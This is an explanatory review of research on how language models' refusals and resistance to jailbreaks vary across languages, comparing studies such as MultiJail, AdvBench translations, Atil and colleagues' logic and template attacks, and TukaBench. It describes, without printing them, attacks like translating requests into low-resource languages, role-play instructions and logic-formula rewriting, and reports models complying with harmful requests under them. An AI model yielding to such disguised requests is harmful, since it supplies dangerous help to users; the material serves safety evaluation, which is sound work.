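# Refusal of Harmful Requests and Resistance to Adversarial Prompts Across Languages

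## Plain requests, adversarial prompts and the languages models know best

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon or cheating someone out of money. How reliably a model refuses depends partly on the language and wording of the request. Since 2023 researchers have reported that models refuse openly harmful requests most reliably in languages with a lot of training text, especially English, and less reliably in languages with little, such as Zulu, Bengali or Telugu. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reported that when the request is put inside a prompt designed to get past the refusal, models refuse less reliably in the languages with more training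 text.

### Where a model's languages and refusals come from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of internet text. This stage gives the model its command of each language and most of its ability to write harmful instructions. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse, by giving it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining. Developers also recruit testers, called red teams, to find harmful requests the model still answers, and then train it to refuse them.

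The text available for pre-training is divided very unequally between languages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. English has made up an even larger share of training sets than of the web. *MEXA* (2024), a study of how English-centred models handle other languages, reports that English made up more than 92% of GPT-3's training text and 89.7% of Llama 2's, while Ukrainian made up 0.07% of Llama 2's. Both models are old, and developers rarely publish such figures in full. Common Crawl, the organisation whose web archive supplies much of this text, has asked speakers of other languages to send it website addresses so that its crawler finds more text in their languages.

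Safety training has been even narrower. North Americans writing mainly in English supplied most of the human feedback on helpfulness for one model that Anthropic studied in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4 typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives three reasons the imbalance is hard to correct. Native speakers are expensive and slow to recruit for such unpleasant work. Machine translation of English examples misses local ones, such as a regional extremist group. And a model with good safety training will often refuse to translate a harmful request into Swahili for use as training material.

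Safety research has the same slant. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing gap between languages, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even some languages with plenty of text are neglected. A model can therefore learn Bengali in pre-training even though its safety training contains hardly any. Only some of what it learns about refusing in English carries over.

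### What the tests count

A language's resource level measures how much text exists for training, not how many people speak it. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of the Common Crawl archive, with high-resource languages above 1%, medium-resource languages from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages below 0.1%. Bengali falls in the low group, although the paper gives it 285 million native speakers. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses a taxonomy that also considers labelled data sets. That taxonomy puts Bengali in the middle group and Arabic and Hindi in the high group, whereas Deng and colleagues class Arabic and Hindi as medium. Findings about "low-resource languages" therefore depend partly on which classification a study uses.

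A plain harmful query, which some papers call a standard query, asks for the harmful thing directly. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is the same request reworded, disguised or surrounded with other text to get the model to answer. Suppose a model has learned to refuse help with reading other people's diaries. "How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing?" is a plain query. The same question placed inside a story about a character without scruples, or rewritten in the notation of formal logic, is an adversarial prompt.

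The model may decline and suggest talking to the sister, which is a refusal. It may propose a good time to look, which in this example counts as the harmful answer. Or it may do neither, and describe the history of diaries or only translate the question into English. Such an off-target response usually means that the model did not understand the question. For example, Yong and colleagues found that in low-resource languages GPT-4 sometimes took a request for a hacking "script" to mean a script for the theatre.

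The unsafe rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmful prompts. For adversarial prompts, it is usually called the attack success rate. Prompts that get off-target responses still count in the total, so a model that understands little can have a low unsafe rate without refusing much. People can label the answers by hand, but when there are thousands in many languages, researchers often use a judge model, a language model instructed to label each answer. *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, uses GPT-4.1 to label answers "refused", "jailbroken" or "deflected". Deng and colleagues translated the answers into English and used GPT-4 to label them "safe", "unsafe" or "invalid". In a trial run, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with those of human evaluators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

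### The first measurements

For the trial run, Deng and colleagues took 15 harmful English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, translated them with Google Translate into 30 languages, ten at each resource level, and gave them to ChatGPT. The average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in the high-resource languages to 55% in the low-resource ones. The sample is small, and Deng and colleagues describe the prompts as crafted to get past safety mechanisms, so 55% is not a typical figure for plain queries.

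Their main data set, MultiJail, is larger and more carefully built. It adds 300 requests from Anthropic's records of red-team conversations, for a total of 315, and native speakers translated each one into nine languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 received every request both on its own and after a role-play instruction that was popular on the web at the time. The instruction was always in English, whatever the language of the request.

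| Language | Resource level | ChatGPT, plain | ChatGPT, with attack | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 0.6% | 72.1% | 1.0% | 28.3% |
| Chinese | High | 2.2% | 81.3% | 3.5% | 41.9% |
| Italian | High | 2.9% | 83.2% | 2.5% | 44.4% |
| Vietnamese | High | 7.9% | 81.3% | 4.8% | 34.3% |
| Arabic | Medium | 6.0% | 82.5% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| Korean | Medium | 9.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% | 34.9% |
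| Thai | Medium | 18.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 46.7% |
| Bengali | Low | 28.3% | 83.2% | 12.7% | 38.4% |
| Swahili | Low | 7.9% | 83.5% | 6.3% | 43.5% |
| Javanese | Low | 8.6% | 71.4% | 11.4% | 52.4% |

On plain queries both models were safest in English. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses rose from 4.3% in the other high-resource languages to 14.9% in the low-resource ones, and GPT-4's rose from 3.6% to 10.2%. The increase is less regular across individual languages than these averages suggest. ChatGPT was as safe in Swahili as in Vietnamese and much less safe in Thai than in either, and Bengali alone accounts for most of its low-resource average. Translation quality seems to matter little, since ChatGPT averaged 11.2% on machine-translated requests and 10.2% on human-translated ones.

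Putting the attack instruction before the request raised unsafe rates in every language and removed most of the pattern. ChatGPT's average unsafe rates for high-, medium- and low-resource languages were 81.9%, 81.5% and 79.4%, and GPT-4's were 40.2%, 37.1% and 44.8%. The pattern did not reverse, since English was still the safest language for GPT-4 and the second safest for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's slight dip in the low-resource group comes entirely from Javanese, where 6% of the answers were off-target, while Swahili had the highest unsafe rate of all ten languages. Deng and colleagues suspected that the instruction dominated the model's behaviour so much that the language of the request hardly mattered.

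A follow-up experiment came much closer to a reversal. Deng and colleagues translated the role-play instruction too, so that ChatGPT received the whole prompt in one language. The average unsafe rate over the nine languages fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages and the smallest in the high-resource ones. The three groups had started within three points of one another, with the low-resource group slightly the lowest, so that group must have finished with the lowest unsafe rate and the high-resource group with the highest. English needed no translation, so its rate stayed at 72.1%, which had been below the average of the other languages and was now well above it. Deng and colleagues discussed this result in one paragraph and tentatively suggested that ChatGPT could not fully follow the instruction in languages it knew less well.

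They also tried plain queries on the chat version of Llama 2, an open model. It gave harmful answers to 1.7% of requests in the low-resource languages and 2.2% in the high-resource ones. These similar rates don't by themselves show equal protection, because 33% of its low-resource answers were off-target, against 6% of its high-resource ones.

Yong and colleagues at Brown University published their test of GPT-4 at about the same time. They machine-translated the 520 requests of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, into twelve languages, and people labelled the answers. The share of harmful answers was 1.0% in English, 53.1% in Zulu, 43.1% in Scots Gaelic, 28.8% in Hmong and 16.0% in Guarani. The paper's best-known number, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of those four languages, which is the success rate of an attacker who tries them all. By the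 same measure, the rate was 21.9% for the four medium-resource languages and 11.0% for the high-resource ones.

The translated requests that Yong and colleagues tested are plain queries under the definitions above, because nothing in the text disguises them. Yong and colleagues call translation an attack, which it is when an English speaker uses it to get around a refusal. For comparison, they also tested English requests with the role-play instruction that Deng and colleagues used. These succeeded 55.8% of the time, about as often as the plain requests in Zulu.

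Some of these harmful answers were probably of little use. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) repeated one of the published successes, a request in Scots Gaelic about explosives. The new answers opened much like the published one, but none contained useful information. Yong and colleagues had themselves noticed that GPT-4's answers to the English role-play prompt were more detailed than its answers in low-resource languages.

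English tends to be the safest language for plain queries, including in some recent models, but not in all of them. Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models on 200 harmful requests in English and on translated variants across 60 languages, with no attack text added. Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the English requests harmfully and 13.7% of the translated ones. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% on both. Llama-3.3-70B was less safe in English, with 13.0% harmful answers compared with 5.3% in translation. The unsafe rate alone does not show whether Llama refused more in the other languages or understood less.

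### The reversal

Atil and colleagues ranked ten languages by safety across six models, separately for plain queries and two kinds of adversarial prompt. English is the safest on plain queries, and Telugu ranks eighth. When the harmful request is written as a logical formula, Telugu is the safest and English ranks last. Telugu is also the safest under the other attack, which combines rules against refusing with optimised text. The researchers conclude that high-resource languages generally have lower unsafe rates than low-resource languages on plain queries but higher rates on adversarial prompts.

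A model's safety in a language involves more than one quantity, so English can rank above Telugu on one and below it on another. This looks paradoxical because we tend to talk about a model being "safer in English", as though there were only one.

The two tests measure different things, however. A plain query tests whether the model recognises an open request for something harmful and declines. An adversarial prompt is built to defeat that recognition. To produce a harmful answer the model must then also make sense of a long or strange prompt and write something usable in reply, which is partly a test of skill in the language. The unsafe rate can be written as a product:

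unsafe rate = (share of prompts the model can follow and answer) × (share of those it does not refuse)

A hypothetical example shows how disguising harmful requests can reverse which language is safer. Suppose a model understands every plain request in English and fails to refuse 2% of them, so its unsafe rate is 2%. In a low-resource language, it understands 80% and fails to refuse 40% of those, for an unsafe rate of 32%. Now suppose the requests are disguised, and in both languages the model fails to refuse 70% of those it understands. If it understands 90% of the disguised requests in English and 50% in the low-resource language, the unsafe rates are 63% and 35%. English is now much less safe than the low-resource language, even though the low-resource language's own unsafe rate rose from 32% to 35%.

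Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei and colleagues that distinguishes two ways safety training can fail. The training may not cover an area where the model is still capable, such as Zulu. Or a prompt may set another of the model's abilities or aims, such as following instructions, against its training to refuse. In a given language, a model can be very prone to one kind of failure and less prone to the other.

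The two orderings are compatible, but that does not show what produces them. The competence explanation, which the invented numbers illustrate, is that attacks fail in low-resource languages because the model cannot follow the prompt or write a usable answer. Deng and colleagues' result with a translated instruction is some evidence for this. The coverage explanation concerns the other factor in the product. It holds that safety training covers plain requests in major languages but not disguised ones, so those languages lose their advantage under attack. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives this explanation some support, since it describes training the model to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice" and treats adversarial prompts as a separate problem. Atil and colleagues suggest a mixture of the two explanations.

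Two other possible explanations concern the tests more than the models. The English-origin explanation is that attacks look stronger in English because people wrote, tuned or selected them in English before translating them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) raises a similar worry about the requests in MultiJail, which were also first written in English and may work more reliably in it. The counting explanation is that part of the reversal comes from how researchers label and count answers, especially off-target ones. In Yong and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 16% of the requests in Guarani, but it refused only 18%, so about two-thirds of its answers were neither harmful nor refusals.

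## The benchmark study that reported the reversal

Atil and colleagues tested whether attacks and defences developed mainly in English work in other languages, and published results for ten languages in November 2025. Following Deng and colleagues, they class English, Spanish, German and Chinese as high-resource languages, Arabic, Turkish and Korean as medium-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource.

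### How the study worked

The study covered six models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service. The other four are open models, which anyone can download. They are two versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable. Newer models have since succeeded all six, so the results describe the models of 2024 and 2025.

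The harmful requests came from two English lists, with 200 from HarmBench, on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment, and 520 from AdvBench, the list Yong and colleagues had used. Each model received every request in every language three times, once as a plain query and once under each of two attacks. The logic attack rewrites the request as a formula in formal logic. The template attack surrounds it with a fixed set of instructions that other researchers had tuned on GPT-4o. This design produces almost 130,000 answers.

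GPT-4o also served as the judge model, labelling each answer safe, unsafe or invalid using instructions written by Deng and colleagues. It judged the answers in their original languages because preliminary experiments had suggested that this was more accurate than translating them into English. To check the labels, native speakers annotated 100 answers in each language except Swahili, for which the researchers had not yet found an annotator. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and between 0.70 and 0.76 in the other seven languages. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.80 as reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Atil and colleagues describe the scores as agreement between annotators but do not say whether GPT-4o counted as one, so it is unclear how often GPT-4o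 and the native speakers chose the same label.

On plain queries, the results broadly match those of 2023. Atil and colleagues compared each model's unsafe rate on HarmBench with its accuracy on MMMLU, a translated general-knowledge exam available in eight of the ten languages (all but Turkish and Telugu). The Spearman correlation was −0.70, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites. This figure pools six models and eight languages, so it could partly reflect better models being both more accurate and safer in every language. By this reference's own calculation, however, the correlation within a single model is still between −0.7 and −1 for five of the six. Sonnet 4 is the exception, with a weak positive correlation of about 0.3. Its highest unsafe rate on plain queries was 6%, in both English, its most accurate language, and Swahili, its least accurate.

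### Ranks and averages

The reversal that Atil and colleagues report is based on rankings, in which English drops from first to last under the logic attack and Telugu comes first under both attacks. Rankings leave out the size of the differences, so a gap of one percentage point can count as much as a gap of fifty. The averages below, which retain that information, were calculated for this reference from their published unsafe rates, with equal weight for every model and language.

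| Requests | Prompt | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Plain | 8.0% | 16.0% | 27.6% |
| HarmBench | Logic attack | 52.0% | 51.4% | 36.8% |
| HarmBench | Template attack | 62.0% | 66.3% | 64.5% |
| AdvBench | Plain | 1.3% | 5.3% | 21.0% |
| AdvBench | Logic attack | 48.1% | 45.4% | 39.6% |
| AdvBench | Template attack | 63.1% | 69.3% | 70.1% |

The logic attack reverses the order on both lists. Low-resource languages have a much higher unsafe rate than high-resource languages on plain queries, but a clearly lower one under attack. The template attack only narrows the gap, as the English role-play instruction did in Deng and colleagues' main experiment. With the template, the average unsafe rate is still slightly higher in low-resource languages on HarmBench and seven points higher on AdvBench.

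Even for the logic attack, the reversal doesn't appear at every step down in resource level. On HarmBench, the medium-resource languages are level with the high-resource ones, and only Bengali, Swahili and Telugu fall below them. The averages for individual languages show how much the reversal depends on these three.

| Language (HarmBench, six models) | Plain | Logic attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
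| English | 7.2% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| Spanish | 6.9% | 46.4% | 55.8% |
| German | 9.1% | 53.2% | 63.0% |
| Chinese | 8.8% | 50.7% | 69.8% |
| Arabic | 10.5% | 55.1% | 65.1% |
| Turkish | 20.8% | 50.6% | 69.5% |
| Korean | 16.7% | 48.5% | 64.2% |
| Bengali | 26.9% | 42.1% | 71.4% |
| Swahili | 24.3% | 39.3% | 67.8% |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 29.0% | 54.2% |

Telugu has the lowest average under the template attack, which agrees with its rank. But Spanish and English have the next lowest, and Bengali, another low-resource language, has the highest. Telugu ranks first because of the two Qwen models and Llama 8B, for which it is the safest of the ten languages. For GPT-4o it is the second least safe. On AdvBench, Spanish has a lower average than Telugu under the template. The evidence for a reversal under the template attack therefore comes largely from Telugu in three models.

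The evidence from the logic attack is stronger. Surprisingly, the average unsafe rate in Telugu was lower with the attack than without it. The attack also lowered unsafe rates in other low-resource languages. Llama 8B's rate in Bengali fell from 54.0% on plain queries to 30.5% under the attack, and Qwen 7B's in Telugu fell from 47.5% to 19.0%. Across the twelve combinations of four open models and three low-resource languages, the attack lowered the unsafe rate in eight. It never did so for these models in a high- or medium-resource language. A gap in safety training cannot easily explain this, since the same models answered many of the same requests when they were undisguised. More likely, the models could not interpret the formulas, or the judge model could not interpret the answers.

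### Stronger and weaker models

If proficiency in the language matters, the reversal should be clearest in the models that are least proficient in low-resource languages. The next table lists the six models by their Swahili accuracy on the MMMLU exam, where guessing among the four answers would score about 25%. Each pair of figures gives the average unsafe rate on HarmBench, first in high-resource languages and then in low-resource ones.

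| Model | Accuracy in Swahili | Plain | Logic attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 75% | 4.1% / 3.3% | 8.4% / 14.7% | 22.5% / 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 4.1% / 5.8% | 56.1% / 59.8% | 21.4% / 52.7% |
| Llama 70B | 59% | 11.0% / 40.2% | 60.1% / 43.2% | 42.9% / 84.8% |
| Llama 8B | 40% | 10.8% / 49.7% | 64.5% / 37.5% | 92.9% / 71.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 39% | 3.8% / 30.2% | 53.5% / 38.5% | 97.3% / 80.7% |
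| Qwen 7B | 35% | 14.1% / 36.3% | 69.5% / 27.2% | 94.9% / 72.0% |

The three models with the lowest Swahili scores show the reversal under both attacks. Their average attack success rates in high-resource and low-resource languages are 62.5% and 34.4% for the logic attack, and 95.0% and 74.6% for the template attack. In the three models with the highest Swahili scores, the logic attack succeeds about equally often in high-resource and low-resource languages (41.5% and 39.2%). The template attack shows the opposite of the reversal in these models, succeeding almost twice as often in low-resource languages (54.3%) as in high-resource ones (28.9%). The template results on AdvBench follow the same pattern, with high-resource and low-resource averages of 96.1% and 81.4% in the low-scoring models and 30.0% and 58.8% in the high-scoring ones.

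The models were divided into these groups after the results were known, and each group has only three models. The stronger models are also larger or come from companies that may have put more work into safety, so the groups differ in more than their accuracy in Swahili. Results also vary within the groups. Sonnet 4 contributes little to the stronger group's gap under the template, and Llama 70B still shows a clear reversal under the logic attack.

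Llama 70B and Qwen 14B are a closer comparison because their accuracy is almost the same in English (81% and 79%) but differs widely in Swahili (59% and 39%). When the logic attack moves from English to Swahili, Llama 70B's unsafe rate falls only from 66.5% to 58.0%, while Qwen 14B's falls from 59.5% to 32.5%. This would be expected if a poor grasp of Swahili was protecting Qwen 14B. In Bengali, however, the attack succeeds less often on Llama 70B than on Qwen 14B (44.5% against 55.5%), even though Llama 70B is again more accurate (63% against 54%).

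The reversal is hard to generalize to the two closed models, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. They show neither half of it on HarmBench, where both have almost no language gap on plain queries and are slightly less safe in low-resource languages under the logic attack. On AdvBench, GPT-4o's average under the logic attack is five points higher in high-resource languages, and Sonnet 4's is four points lower.

The template attack's effect on Sonnet 4 varies widely by language. In English, the template lowered the model's unsafe rate on HarmBench from 6.0% to zero. Atil and colleagues report that the model usually recognised the prompt as an attempt to trick it. In one example, it identified the trick in its English reply and declined, but complied with the same request in Turkish. Its unsafe rates under the template were 44.0% in Turkish, 45.0% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. These languages span all three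 resource levels, so a lack of training text is unlikely to fully explain the high rates. Sonnet 4 may have learned to spot this kind of prompt only in English and a few other languages.

### The languages Meta trained for safety

Meta's published account of Llama's safety training allows a rough test of that idea. According to Meta's *Responsible Use Guide*, the company did not optimise or safety-tune Llama 3.1 for languages beyond the eight it officially supports. NVIDIA, which distributes a version of the model, lists these as English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Atil and colleagues tested three of the eight.

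Under the template attack on HarmBench, Llama 70B gave harmful answers to 47.5% of requests in English and 23.5% in both Spanish and German. The rates in the seven unsupported languages ranged from 77.0% to 92.0%. The gap was as large on AdvBench, where the rates were 20% to 54% in the supported languages and 84% to 96% in the others. Chinese is a high-resource language, and Llama 70B's exam accuracy is similar in Chinese (72%) and German (75%). But the template succeeded 77.0% of the time in Chinese and 23.5% in German. For this model and this attack, safety training predicts the unsafe rate better than resource level does.

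*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes that training. Meta found that safety learned in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages and that each language needed its own good safety data, though some benefited more than others from what the model had learned elsewhere. Meta also trained the models on adversarial prompts, a term it uses for both direct harmful requests and elaborate jailbreaks. The training data went beyond direct requests, because it included machine-made variants modelled on new kinds of attack. This may be why Llama 70B resisted the template in the supported languages.

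There are two complications. First, Llama 8B supports the same eight languages but had almost no resistance to the template, with unsafe rates of 94% to 98% in English, Spanish and German. The Meta report partly explains this, since Meta's 8B models needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70B models to become comparably safe. Second, Llama 70B had no such protection from the logic attack. Its unsafe rates in the three supported languages were 57.0% to 66.5%, about the same as in Chinese, Turkish and Swahili. Its safety training seems to have carried over to the template but not to the logic attack. Three supported languages, all European and written in the Latin alphabet, are also too few to draw a firm conclusion.

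### What the defences did

Atil and colleagues tried two defences. The first, self-verification, instructs the model to check its draft against safety rules before giving a final answer. It helped the stronger models most. GPT-4o's unsafe rates under the logic attack fell by 67–94%, depending on the language, while Qwen 14B's rates under the template fell by only 4–26%. The instruction sometimes raised unsafe rates. Llama 70B's rate under the template in English rose from 47.5% to about 85%. Languages that were less safe before the defence generally stayed less safe after it.

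The second defence was a small classifier that checks each answer and blocks the harmful ones. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen 7B's answers to plain queries. It did well on answers to both attacks, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.89 (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that are flagged, and 1 is perfect). Its best score on other models' answers to plain queries was 0.68. The classifier also treated off-target answers as unsafe, so these scores use a slightly broader definition of "unsafe" than the unsafe rates above.

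### What the design leaves open

The largest uncertainty is which language the models read. Atil and colleagues do not say how they translated the harmful requests, or whether they translated the template. If the template stayed in English, the models needed to understand only one sentence in the other language. That would resemble Deng and colleagues' main experiment and might explain why the template attack shows no reversal on average. Atil and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o mixed languages in its unsafe Turkish answers, which is consistent with an English template but does not prove there was one.

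In the logic attack, an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, first turned the English requests into logical formulas, which consist of symbols and predicates. Predicates are the words for properties and actions, such as "cat" and "sleeps" in a formula for "every cat sleeps". Atil and colleagues report that they then translated only the predicate names and left the logical form alone. The Telugu prompts therefore contained isolated Telugu words without the grammar that would normally help to make sense of them. Poor performance on such a prompt could reflect either a weak command of Telugu or badly chosen words.

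When Atil and colleagues replaced the predicate names with synonyms, unsafe rates on HarmBench changed by about 10 points on average. The change was 30 points for GPT-4o in Telugu and 31 for Qwen 7B in English. English and Telugu, which are at opposite ends of the logic ranking, were also the two languages most sensitive to wording, with average changes of 14 and 17 points. The paper reports the size of each change but not its direction, so it is unclear whether the synonyms brought the two languages closer together or moved them further apart. The gap between high- and low-resource languages under the logic attack is 15 points on HarmBench and 8 on AdvBench, so a different set of translated words could alter it noticeably.

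The unsafe rate can vary widely between benchmarks. Under the logic attack in Telugu, Qwen 7B's unsafe rate was 19.0% on HarmBench and 77.7% on AdvBench, although its rates on plain Telugu queries were almost equal, at 47.5% and 51.2%. The two benchmarks contain different requests, but no other model has a difference nearly as large in that language under that attack. Atil and colleagues also looked for features of the formulas that made the attack succeed, and found that negation was associated with more success on HarmBench but less on AdvBench.

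Off-target answers are a further limitation, which the authors acknowledge. They report only unsafe rates, not the number of invalid answers. Every HarmBench rate in their paper is a multiple of half a percentage point, consistent with dividing by 200, so the invalid answers evidently stayed in the total and lowered the unsafe rates. Some answers under the logic attack were probably off-target, since Sonnet 4 sometimes responded by explaining how to read the formula.

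The 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites the study by Atil and colleagues for the finding that both attacks carry over poorly between languages, with low-resource languages "remaining more vulnerable". Atil and colleagues concluded the opposite about attacks. On average, their results support the review's reading for the template attack and their own for the logic attack.

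### Four explanations and their predictions

Atil and colleagues suggest that models may be better at interpreting logical formulas and other unusual prompts in high-resource languages because they are more proficient in those languages, but that developers may not have trained them well to refuse such prompts. The competence, coverage, English-origin and counting explanations could all be true, but they predict different things.

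If attacks succeed less often in low-resource languages because models are less competent in them, the reversal should fade as models improve in those languages. It should also be stronger for attacks that are hard to follow, and weaker when the attack text stays in a language the model knows well. Disguising a request should make off-target answers more common in low-resource languages. The split between stronger and weaker models fits this explanation, as do the cases where the logic attack lowered the unsafe rate. *The Language Barrier* (2024) also reported that GPT-4 followed instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, and *TukaBench* links low attack success in African languages to answers that fail to engage with the request, with fewer refusals than in English. The Spanish results are harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o is nearly as accurate in Spanish as in English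 (84% against 87%), but the logic attack succeeded 44.0% of the time in Spanish and 61.0% in English.

The coverage explanation attributes the cause to safety training, and predicts that unsafe rates under attack will depend on which languages and kinds of prompt the developers included in it. Training a model to refuse disguised requests in one language should lower the unsafe rate in that language, even without a change in the model's general ability. Measurements inside a model should show that disguising a request weakens the internal activity that normally leads to refusal, as much in English as in Telugu. Llama 70B's results under the template suggest that coverage matters, though they also show that safety training in major languages can extend to some disguised requests.

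If developers had trained a model to refuse plain requests in English but had not trained it to refuse disguised requests in any language, disguising a request would remove English's advantage and leave the languages roughly equal. This gap in training coverage would not by itself make the model less resistant in English than in Telugu. For a reversal to occur, something else must make the attack less effective in Telugu, such as weaker comprehension, poor translation or the way the answers are counted.

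Poor translation is part of the English-origin explanation, so attacks that native speakers write or tune in their own language should work about as well as English attacks do in English, at least where the model knows the language well enough. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) is consistent with this, as it attributes weaker attacks in African languages to translation quality. English should also differ from other high-resource languages, because only the English prompts are untranslated. The logic attack fits that prediction, averaging 57.8% in English and between 46.4% and 53.2% in Spanish, German and Chinese. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports a similar difference, with attacks succeeding 27.8% of the time in English and 22.6% in Spanish. Attacks that relied on images were more effective in Spanish, however, so the disadvantage of English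 may be specific to attacks that work through wording.

The template attack results count against the English-origin explanation. GPT-4o's unsafe rate under the template was 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali. If the explanation were right, the model should be most vulnerable in English, because the attack's designers tuned the template on GPT-4o. OpenAI may have since trained the model against such prompts, in which case stronger safety training in English could be masking any advantage the attack had in that language.

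The counting explanation predicts that the reversal will shrink or disappear when researchers report refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers separately, or when native speakers replace the judge model. For the logic attack on HarmBench, a fairly large share of off-target answers would be enough to remove the reversal. If 29% of the answers in low-resource languages were off-target and none of those in high-resource languages were, the unsafe rate among the remaining answers would be about 52% in both groups. The competence explanation also predicts many off-target answers, but the two explanations differ on how to interpret them. A prompt that confuses a model does fail to get harmful help, but that failure is weak evidence of how well the model refuses.

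Telling these explanations apart requires tests that measure understanding and refusal separately. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports such a test of 61 model configurations, although it used MultiJail's requests without either of Atil and colleagues' attacks. The unsafe rate was highest in English for 22 configurations, including all 16 versions of Grok, xAI's model family. The researchers then checked whether Grok's apparently safe answers in other languages came from incomprehension. They put the rate of incomprehension at 2.2%, and after they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 points less safe than every low-resource language. Neither misunderstanding nor the way misunderstood prompts are counted can explain much of that gap. The English-origin explanation remains possible because MultiJail's requests were originally written in English.

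## How counting refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings changes the result

Atil and colleagues did not report off-target answers, so their results do not show how often an attack failed because the model refused and how often because it misunderstood the prompt. Studies that count refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers separately show how much this distinction can matter.

### Two quantities in one rate

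The unsafe rate is engagement multiplied by compliance. Engagement is the share of prompts that get a harmful answer or a refusal, and compliance is the share of those prompts that get a harmful answer. Researchers can calculate both once they count refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier study by Shen and colleagues separated the two.

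The numbers in the next table are invented, but their products are close to Atil and colleagues' HarmBench averages for plain queries and the logic attack.

| | Plain query | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 0.98 × 0.08 = 8% | 0.95 × 0.55 = 52% |
| Low-resource language | 0.85 × 0.33 = 28% | 0.45 × 0.80 = 36% |

In this example, the unsafe rates reverse under attack, and the low-resource language looks safer only because the model fails to engage with more than half of the disguised prompts. When the model does engage, it complies more often in the low-resource language in both columns, 33% against 8% and 80% against 55%.

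Other splits fit the 36% unsafe rate equally well. It is also 0.90 × 0.40, which would mean that the model engages with nearly all the disguised prompts and does resist them better than in the high-resource language. It is also about 0.65 × 0.55, which would make compliance equal in the two languages. Compliance could be anywhere from 36%, if no answers are off-target, to 100%, if the model never refuses. Misunderstanding could therefore produce the whole reversal, but finding out whether it did requires counting the off-target answers.

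Even with those counts, compliance describes only the prompts the model engaged with, so it does not show how the model would have responded to the others if it had understood them.

### Plain requests in African languages

*TukaBench* counts refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. It has three sets of harmful prompts: 100 from an existing English benchmark, the same 100 adapted to African settings, and 343 new ones on local subjects such as forged exam results. The researchers dropped candidates for the third set that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, so that set is harder than a random selection would be. Native speakers corrected machine translations of all three sets, and GPT-4.1 labelled the answers.

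Averaged over sixteen models, the share of harmful answers was similar in English (15.8%) and the African languages (17.2%), but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and off-target answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Compliance, which is the harmful share after excluding off-target answers, rose from 16.8% to 21.5% when calculated from these published averages. The African averages leave out Xhosa, which is missing for some models. The published rows for individual models give slightly different African averages of 16.7% harmful, 63.5% refused and 19.8% off-target.

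The next table gives the rates for eight of the models, first in English and then in the African languages. The last column shows harmful answers as a share of harmful answers plus refusals.

| Model | Harmful | Refused | Off-target | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% / 38.1% | 56.3% / 17.8% | 3.8% / 44.1% | 41.5% / 68.2% |
| Grok-3 | 32.8% / 31.5% | 59.4% / 45.8% | 7.8% / 22.7% | 35.6% / 40.8% |
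| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% / 32.6% | 81.0% / 43.4% | 5.0% / 24.0% | 14.6% / 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% / 9.3% | 90.7% / 83.1% | 3.5% / 7.6% | 6.0% / 10.1% |
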